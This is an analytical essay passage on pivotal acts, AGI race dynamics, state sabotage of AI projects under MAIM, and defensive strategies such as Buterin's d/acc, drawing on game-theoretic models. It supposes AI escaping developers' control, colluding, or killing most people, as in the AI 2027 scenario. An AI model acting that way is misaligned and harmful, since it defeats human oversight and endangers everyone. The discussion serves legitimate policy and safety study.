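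He even wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation that is building one unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear device that emits an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which disables electronics with much less other damage than explosives. He calls this proposal Idea A, for "alright". Idea B, for "bad", is that AGI developers should plan to build such devices themselves. Most people accept that a fire brigade may break down a door, but they would be wary of a neighbour who collected axes to do the same.

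The distinction answers the complaint that somebody must be able to stop a rogue project. It also removes one motive for racing, because the company that builds the best AI would no longer also control the weapon. But "humanity" can't build the devices itself, so some state or international body would have to hold them. One commenter objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and another called Idea A obviously impossible in real life.

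If one state held the off-switches, other states would have reason to be alarmed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national policy, lists "exotic EMP devices" among the weapons that could let one state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A device that could shut down a country's AI could presumably shut down much of its economy too. Moving the switch from a company to a government may therefore reassure other companies but frighten other governments. Several states could perhaps avoid this by sharing control of the switch, and the paper mentions joint off-switches.

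### The missing comparison

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting governments to act together. Even if planning a forceful act creates enemies, it might still be the better option. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success multiple orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how other people would react, and he cited the world's failure to ban gain-of-function research as evidence against regulation. Another commenter argued more mildly that the people Critch criticised weren't committing a fallacy but were more pessimistic than he was about gathering evidence and persuading institutions.

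Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without considering the intentions that lead up to it. This doesn't fully answer Wentworth, who said he had allowed for those intentions and is right that a list of costs can't settle the question. An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the odds. Suppose that coordination would end the danger with probability *q* if no laboratory planned to use force, that a plan to use force halves this probability, and that the plan has a 10% chance of ending the danger by itself. With the plan, the total chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × *q*/2. The plan raises the chance of success from 5% to about 12% if *q* is 5%, but lowers it from 30% to about 24% if *q* is 30%. The chance is the same with or without the plan when *q* is about 18%.

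This calculation is biased in the plan's favor because it assumes people could still coordinate after the plan failed. If failure always ruled that out, the plan would be the worse choice whenever coordination had more than a 10% chance of success. The calculation also considers only one laboratory. If ten laboratories adopted the same plan, all ten would damage trust, but probably only one would ever be in a position to act.

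Wentworth's own estimate, that a unilateral act is about 100 times as likely to succeed as working through governments, requires much more pessimism about governments. Since no probability can exceed 1, the chance of success through governments would have to be 1% at most. If a unilateral act had a 10% chance, governments would have a 0.1% chance.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano accepts that halting powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear, and he says COVID lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to such a challenge. But he argues that anyone who prefers overwhelming force to ordinary political influence must be extremely confident about the details of the policy situation. He says someone who knew much more about government than he does might justify that confidence, but he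 doesn't think Yudkowsky has. The same criticism applies to Wentworth. Even if governments will probably fail, it doesn't follow that a laboratory is a hundred times more likely to succeed, and Wentworth offered little support for that figure beyond the gain-of-function case.

The choice may also be less sharp than Wentworth's comparison suggests. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler of the world would need no technical brilliance, but any realistic strategy needs some of both. On this view, the damage to trust matters most to a laboratory whose AI is powerful but not overwhelming, because it still needs allies and planning a forceful act drives them away.

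### Taking the chance if it comes

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agreed that it was not necessarily a good idea to found a company in order to commit a pivotal act. But he thought that if a good team happened to find itself with an AI that could destroy all competing projects, it should perhaps take the opportunity. The team could infer from its position that AI was advancing fast, that competitors were probably close behind, and that regulation was clearly inadequate, since it had failed to stop this team.

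Alexander didn't think such a norm would speed up the race. Bad people who wanted power would perform pivotal acts regardless. Good people should be just as happy for another good team to act first, so they would have no reason to race each other.

Alexander's proposal would avoid some of the harm Critch describes. A laboratory with no plan to attack anyone needn't recruit people who are hostile to outsiders, and its departing staff have no plan to reveal. But competitors care what the leader will do with its power, regardless of when it decides. If everyone knew that good laboratories followed Alexander's norm, each competitor would expect the winner to shut it down. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch extends his criticism to institutions that are merely willing to carry out a pivotal act, as laboratories following Alexander's norm would be.

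Commenters also doubted that a team would learn as much from being in this position as Alexander thought. An AI might spend a month finding a few bugs in widely used software, then use them to write something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. That might be enough to destroy competing projects, but it wouldn't show that AI was advancing especially fast or that the team had to act at once. Another reply was that a team that reasoned well would have reached Alexander's conclusions long before it had the AI. If so, his distinction is hard to maintain, because a laboratory that foresees the opportunity and knows it would act on it already has something close to a plan.

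Alexander worried more about a team acting before it was sure that its own AI was aligned. He regarded this decision as an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, and asked whether there was any reason to think teams would get it systematically wrong. There are at least two reasons. The first is that any team in this position can act alone, so the most confident team decides for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If five teams got that far and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its AI safe enough, there would be a 41% chance that at least one made the mistake. The second is the pressure Critch described, because a team that fears its competitors wants to believe that its AI is ready.

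Alexander's argument is strongest at the moment of decision, when any damage to trust has already happened. A team with a safe AI and good evidence that the next laboratory would kill everyone would have a powerful reason to use force, whatever it had promised. Competitors can work this out in advance, so they may not believe a laboratory that renounces force. This commitment problem affects Critch's position as much as Alexander's, because a laboratory can sincerely follow Critch's advice and still fail to reassure anyone.

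### Fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

According to Critch, the successful laboratories of 2022 did not advocate forceful pivotal acts. The closest evidence of how laboratories would react to a competitor planning one comes from OpenAI, whose founders feared that a competitor would use AGI to rule the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails.

The fear predates OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google, which owns DeepMind, to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. In November, Greg Brockman, another founder, still hoped they would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely and talked about humanity winning rather than any one company.

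Less than three weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman suggested raising each team member's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers "to try to kill it". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

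The same fear later affected the founders' relations with each other. In 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it, at least initially. In an email titled "Honest Thoughts" (OpenAI, 2024), Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear, so they thought it would be a mistake to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

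Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI. Brockman and Sutskever replied that the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to him, and that he might choose to keep it as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended now. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment because they didn't understand what he wanted. They said they had kept quiet about these concerns because they were afraid of harming the relationship. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

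These emails give good support to Critch's claim about racing. The founders hurried because they believed a competitor might use AGI to dominate everyone. In July 2017 Sutskever was calling for "an overwhelming hardware advantage" to set the conditions under which AGI would be created. The emails also give some support to the claim about internal distrust, although the quarrel was over who would control OpenAI, not over a plan to attack anyone. Nobody in these exchanges expresses a fear of sabotage or physical harm.

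Other explanations fit much of the same behaviour, since start-ups compete for staff and fight over shares without any theory of world domination. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) concluded that the trial had strengthened a public fear that AI's leaders care less about saving humanity than about money, power and personal rivalries. OpenAI also chose and published the emails to defend itself against Musk, so they are likely to show him at his worst.

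The trial gave one small example of how a laboratory in a hurry can treat dissent. Local News Matters reports that Musk called a young safety researcher a "jackass" at an all-staff meeting after the researcher warned him that a race for AGI could be unsafe. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the defence argued that Musk had known about and supported the plans for a for-profit company and had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whose distrust was justified.

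In January 2018, when Musk was warning that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, Brockman wrote in an email that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would rather lose a close race than destroy the world trying to win. So people who fear a competitor's dictatorship can still recognise a limit to the risks they should take. But recognising that limit did not make Brockman want to slow down. In the same email, he proposed a massive data centre and growth from about 40 employees at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

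The emails are strong evidence against Alexander's assumption that good teams would be happy to let each other act. All four men said they wanted AGI to benefit humanity. They worked in the same organisation and knew each other well, but they still couldn't agree to let one of them control it. Competing companies, let alone countries, would have less reason to trust each other.

They also complicate Critch's argument. They don't establish that DeepMind planned to rule anyone; the "philosophy" was Musk's description of DeepMind. If suspicion alone can have these effects, an open plan to shut down competitors would very probably do more damage. But giving up such a plan would undo only part of the harm, because competitors might still suspect the laboratory.

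### Sabotage between states

Governments have more to lose than companies, and more ways to respond. A laboratory able to restrict the world's computers would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all opposition. Christiano's warning about how states would see such a laboratory applies even if it sincerely intended only to restrict computers, because states would have only the laboratory's word for that.

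Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack first. The rivals are in danger either way, because everyone may die if the state loses control of a superintelligence, and they will be at its mercy if it keeps control.

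A rival can start by sabotaging an AI project quietly. Its spies find out what the project is doing, and then hackers or insiders interfere with training so that the finished AI is disappointing. Because training runs are unpredictable, the owner may not notice the sabotage. If this isn't enough, the rival can openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary.

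They also think the owner could do little to prevent this. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example close to Critch's argument. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily observe such a project, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait passively for it to succeed. In one outcome they consider, the United States pulls ahead and keeps control of its AI but obtains neither a superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power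 hardly changes, but China condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, so the attempt does lasting harm even though the United States never attacks China.

In most of their argument, though, intentions matter much less than capabilities. They treat a rival with a vastly more powerful AI as a national emergency whatever it plans to do, and a careless project as being as dangerous as an aggressive one. A company that had sincerely renounced force would still be a target if it neared superintelligence. Critch's advice may therefore reassure other laboratories more than it reassures foreign governments.

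The historical evidence for their prediction of how China would react is mixed. They cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials, who seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, and both countries went on to build large arsenals. Stuxnet shows that states sometimes sabotage a dangerous programme in secret. This history makes covert sabotage of an AI project quite plausible, but gives weaker support to the claim that rivals would reliably stop such a project.

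The threat works only if states can tell which projects warrant it, and Rendall and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be hard to assess from outside. Suppose one large project in ten is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. For every hundred projects, they would identify nine of the ten real bids and wrongly suspect nine of the ninety harmless ones. If states sabotaged every suspected project, half of their targets would be harmless.

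Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and want states to inspect each other's projects, perhaps using AIs that can report whether a site obeys the rules without revealing its secrets. They would also like states to agree on which kinds of sabotage are more serious, build data centres far from cities, and leave them unfortified. These proposals are hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM is already the default and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to preserve a similar balance, even though missiles can be counted and so are easier to monitor than AI projects.

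A state that prepares to sabotage its rivals' AI has the kind of intention that Critch warns laboratories against, yet Hendrycks and colleagues want such preparations to be common knowledge because they expect them to keep the peace. The two positions are compatible only if the threat has clear limits. Under MAIM, a state can avoid attack by staying out of the race for dominance, and can then expect its rivals to leave its ordinary AI services alone. A laboratory that plans to shut down every other AGI project gives its competitors no such option, because however carefully they behave, they can keep their projects only by winning the race or stopping the laboratory first.

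## How do a decisive prize and a shared prize change a race?

Competitors have more to lose by coming second if they expect the winner to shut them down. A small game with invented numbers shows how this changes their choices. Two equally capable actors each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each, and *p* is the probability that an AGI causes one. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets *u*₁ and the loser *u*₂. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

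Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −0.5, and *p* is 30%. The winner takes control of all later AI development, so the world runs the risk only once even if both actors race. An actor that races alone gets 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4. An actor that holds while the other races gets 0.7 × (−0.5) − 0.3 = −0.65. If both race and survive, each gets 0.25 on average, so racing when the other also races is worth 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.125.

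| Payoff to one actor | The other holds | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −0.65 |
| Race | 0.4 | −0.125 |

The actors are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up with −0.125 when they could have had 0.

Now suppose both actors believe that whoever wins will split the gains equally. The total is still 0.5, so each gets 0.25. An actor that races alone gets 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.125, so neither wants to start a race, and mutual holding becomes stable. If one races anyway, the other gets −0.125 whether or not it joins.

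A smaller share can keep two cautious actors from starting a race without stopping one that has already begun. If the winner kept 0.42 and gave the loser 0.08, an actor racing alone would still get slightly less than 0, so neither would start. But an actor that saw the other racing would get about −0.24 by holding and −0.125 by joining in, so it would join.

In this game, an equal split prevents only the races that both actors expect to lose from. If *p* is below 20%, an actor that races alone expects a gain, and so does the actor that holds, so the split doesn't prevent the race. At 10%, each gets 0.125.

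### If nobody can stop the loser

A smaller prize makes it easier to isolate the effect of a decisive act. If winning is worth 0.5 and losing 0, with *p* still at 30%, racing alone has an expected value of 0.05, so somebody may be tempted to start.

If the winner can shut down the other project, an actor whose rival is racing should race too, because racing has an expected value of −0.125 and holding has one of −0.3. If neither can shut the other down, two racers will build two AGIs and run the risk twice. The chance that both AGIs are safe is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so racing has an expected value of 0.49 × 0.25 − 0.51 = −0.3875, and holding is better. The second actor's reason to hold is that a second project would add danger, and the prospect of a decisive act removes that reason.

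This supports Critch's claim that planning a forceful act makes competitors race, but it doesn't yet show that the world is worse off. With a decisive act, two actors race and the winner stops the loser, so the risk is 30%. Without one, a single actor races and the risk is also 30%. The average payoff is −0.125 in both cases. The decisive act has an advantage if the actors misjudge each other, because without it both might race with neither able to stop the other, which would raise the risk to 51%.

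The plan therefore increases the danger in these outcomes only if competition makes each project riskier. Suppose haste raises *p* from 30% to 40% when both actors race. Each then gets −0.25, which is worse than before but still better than holding while the other races. The second actor would prefer to hold only if haste raised *p* above 44%. So a race can become considerably more dangerous before the danger discourages anyone from joining.

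Rendall and colleagues argue that in practice a race would probably leave less time for the alignment problem and divert resources from safety research, and that it would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

### How competitors trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) treat haste as a choice each competitor makes. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

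A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. An entirely selfish team will have high enmity if the winner takes everything, even if it doesn't hate its rivals. When the two-player game is rescaled to fit this model, enmity is 0.75 in the first version, about 0.33 in the second, and 0 with an equal split.

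If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by *ε* if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 0.75 produces a 33% risk and an enmity of 0.33 produces none.

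Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is known, the leader can afford a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*. At that level, the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning would no longer be worthwhile. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1:

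| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. A plan to shut down the losers would raise enmity, because it makes a rival's success worse for everyone else.

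Adding teams usually increases the risk too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry is split among more firms, resources shift towards speed. But Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many others. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%.

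*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has begun to test such behaviour on people. In each round, pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, while a single round paid at most 2.4. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This fits the idea that a large prize makes the player who is behind reckless, but the unsafe option also paid more in every round. The players also weren't risking a disaster that would strike both of them, since the risk of a setback fell only on those who won or tied for first.

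### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

In a race to build something that could kill everyone, fear might be expected to slow the racers down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't once the race is under way. He models two players who can deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, the AGI is safe with probability *π*, and an unsafe one costs each player *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of a successful AGI. The payoffs are:

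- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player deploys as soon as leading has the higher payoff, which happens when *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*]. *D* has no effect on that threshold.

Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and an AGI has a 70% chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, a player will deploy once AGI is worth about 14. But its own expected payoff from deploying is negative until AGI is worth about 57, and the two players' combined payoff is negative until it is worth 100. Tan calls the range from 14 to 57 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range by raising only its upper limit.

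Sharing the prize raises the lower limit. In this example, promising the follower 43% of the prize would delay deployment until AGI was worth 100, the point at which deploying it benefits the players jointly. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000, the follower would need 49%. With an equal split, neither player would deploy merely to get ahead of the other. The required share is never more than half, but it comes close to half when the catastrophe is very bad, so a token share for the follower would do little to delay deployment.

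Tan also considers making the leader post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To reproduce the joint optimum, the collateral would have to be 2*D*, twice one player's loss from global ruin, which he admits nobody could pay. A smaller sum would still delay deployment somewhat, but it would not reduce the advantage of winning.

Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about fear, since in their model a severe enough catastrophe makes both states pause. The two results are compatible because fear can keep a race from starting yet fail to stop one that has begun. Tan's player assumes that its rival will deploy if it doesn't, so waiting gives it no protection. Likewise, in the first version of the two-player game, joining a race beats holding by 0.525 however bad the catastrophe is. The severity does matter to an actor deciding whether to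 start a race. If the catastrophe were worth −3 instead of −1, racing alone would be worth −0.2, and mutual holding would be stable even without sharing.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be used to calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for states to pause rather than race. The figures here assume two equally capable states, a 15% risk from racing, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty illustrated in the preprint. If the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but a state will pause while its rival races only if the catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad. Between these two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust, because each state prefers to do whatever the other does. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

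The prize may be smaller than the racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. If they are right, persuading governments of this would reduce the incentive to race much as sharing the prize would, without requiring anyone to give anything up. A credible plan for a pivotal act would undermine that argument, because it would imply that the winner can dominate everyone.

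### Races in which rivals can respond

Most of these models allow each player one choice, but real competitors can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that do both continuously. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. While the leading AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means letting capability advance no faster than safety.

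In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever capability is ahead. If that rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not. Between these two values, the firms may end up either pacing or racing, although both would prefer pacing. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1.

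The width of the trap is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it shrinks as rivals do each other less harm. If *β* fell to 0.5, the trap would run only from 0.75 to 1. Firms would then race at some rates where they could previously have paced, but only because racing together had become more profitable for both. Sharing had the same effect in the two-player game, where it removed only the races that players didn't want.

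Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its internal AI development for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can use information only to judge how close the contest is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects. It would calm rivals while AGI was far off, but a laggard that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

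*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race the prize might explain. In its scenario, three laboratories go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen development to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

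Gan then lets the laboratories choose separately but awards the prize by lottery, whatever their speed. For laboratories that care only about their average payoff, this is equivalent to an equal split. Going faster no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning, so they take 55 months and the risk is 12%. Removing the contest therefore achieves most of what the common rule does. In the original race, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 7.5 points come from the contest, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other laboratories, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience.

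These figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on how Gan set up the model. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest therefore had to explain whatever the other two forces couldn't. The results also depend on the order in which he changes the incentives. If he first makes each laboratory count all the harm its own research adds, the risk falls to 33% before he changes the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, but only 44% if the risk from racing is 25%. Sharing the prize still helps in each version, but its importance depends on how dangerous the race is to begin with.

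Partly reducing the prize would also help. When Gan cuts it from a half to a quarter of what the laboratories have at stake, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If only one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls less, to 57%.

### Sharing safety research

Laboratories could share what they learn about safety without changing the prize. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the gains of the race, to speed up safety research. The paper builds on Tan's model, in which the chance that an AGI is safe rises with time spent on research. In the earlier winner-take-all example, raising that chance from 70% to 90% would shrink the suicide region from a range of 43 to a range of 11. The region would disappear only if AGI became perfectly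 safe.

In Gan's model, laboratories offset part of any improvement in safety research by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by devoting 61% of their computing power to capability research instead of 50%, and the risk ends up at 66%. For the larger improvements he tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, because in their model faster safety research lets a firm pace while giving up less growth. Even in their model, a race remains possible however fast safety advances.

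Gan finds a much larger effect from sharing capability research. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan acknowledges that this is an ideal case, since real laboratories publish late and keep some work private. His model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may also delay entry to learn from other firms' experiments at no cost to themselves. A first-mover advantage can instead cause premature deployment, which becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike.

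### Rivals and bystanders outside the model

The two-player game gives mutual holding a value of 0, which assumes that nobody else will build AGI. Under the first version's payoffs, if two actors held while a third raced and won, each of the two would get −0.65 and could do better by joining the race. An agreement to share therefore has to include everyone capable of winning. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the models treat each company or state as a single decision-maker, and none of those described here lets a losing actor sabotage the leader.

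Sharing may fail even between two players if each believes that it is the safer one. Tan adds this belief to his model and finds that it gives a player a further reason to deploy first, worth *D* times the supposed difference in safety. In the earlier example, a player that thought its own AGI was 70% likely to be safe and its rival's 60% would value the difference at 100 × 0.1 = 10, which covers the cost of deployment. An equal split wouldn't remove this motive, because the player is trying to prevent a catastrophe rather than win a larger share. The players most afraid of AGI would then have the strongest reason to race. Someone who plans a pivotal act to save the world probably believes that their own AGI is the safer one.

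Most of these calculations leave out people outside the race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and Gan's common rule maximises what the laboratories have at stake. Sharing among the racers aligns their incentives with one another's but does not by itself protect anyone else. When the risk in the two-player game is 10% and the two actors split the gains, each expects 0.125 from a race and neither has reason to object, but a third country that would suffer the same catastrophe and receive no share expects −0.1.

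## Could defensive technology given to everyone be enough?

Defensive technology could also protect people outside the race, since vaccines and secure software are useful even to a country that could never build an AGI. Under one proposal, the first holders of aligned AI would use it to repair the world's software, detect and treat new diseases, and watch for AI systems that have escaped their developers' control. They would then share the results with everyone, including their rivals, and nobody would lose any hardware.

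Such a shield could be imperfect and still be better for the weaker actors than an attack. In the three-actor example, the rival prefers shared defence to losing its hardware if the remaining risk is below about 36%, and the third country prefers it below 37.5%. If the risk was 40% to begin with, a small reduction would be enough for both. But the three actors' combined outcome is better under the attack unless the shield brings the risk below about 19%. If the initial risk is as high as Yudkowsky estimates, which is much more than 40%, the shield would have to reduce it by far more.

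### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known programme of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position "d/acc". The "acc" is short for acceleration, and Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies and not others.

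In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defines the aim as making defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks neither goal works without the other. If attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who never gives up power. But a central authority that runs the defence may itself be the source of the danger. He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

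His example of success is a pandemic in 2042 that dies out within two months. Filters already clean most indoor air, pocket testers detect the new virus from a single breath, and any modern hospital can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected.

AI safety researchers objected that defensive technology might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but it could be three. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism he received, and he added two proposals. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. The second, if liability wasn't enough, is the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to buy time to build defences. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless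 they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. Buterin regards this as a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now.

Buterin's signature scheme has a lot in common with a pivotal act. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, his example of a pivotal act was an AI that is told to "Solve the entire d/acc roadmap and burn every chip farm" and then disappears. His scheme keeps the defences and the delay, but governments could agree to it in advance, and it would work without destroying anyone's chips.

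Buterin's later essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario acquires enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories, he argues, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors and air filters. These defences could help without guaranteeing victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down every wolf, and he wants AI to spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead.

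### When defence is enough

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, considers a conflict between several powerful AIs. He says defence would fail, and somebody would have to act pre-emptively, if some form of attack took few resources or was easy to hide, and could also either beat the available defences or let a slightly smarter side beat a much better equipped one. If there is no such attack, many reasonably well-aligned AIs could protect the world, provided that they don't collude and the most capable AI isn't too far ahead of the next.

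To explain the role of intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones. One has an intelligence of 100 on an invented scale, and the other has 150. If the less intelligent AI needs twice as many drones to make up the difference, people and their AIs have a good chance, because they start with nearly all the world's factories and weapons. If it needs a thousand times as many, a small lead in intelligence could decide the war.

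The cost of making a weapon matters because people can sometimes ban expensive weapons that they can't defend against. Nobody has a good defence against a large nuclear attack, but the world has managed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because they require scarce uranium and a complicated industry. Limiting their spread would have been hopeless if anyone could make a bomb from household materials. Yudkowsky's microscopic machines, made from proteins bought online, would be the worst case in all these respects.

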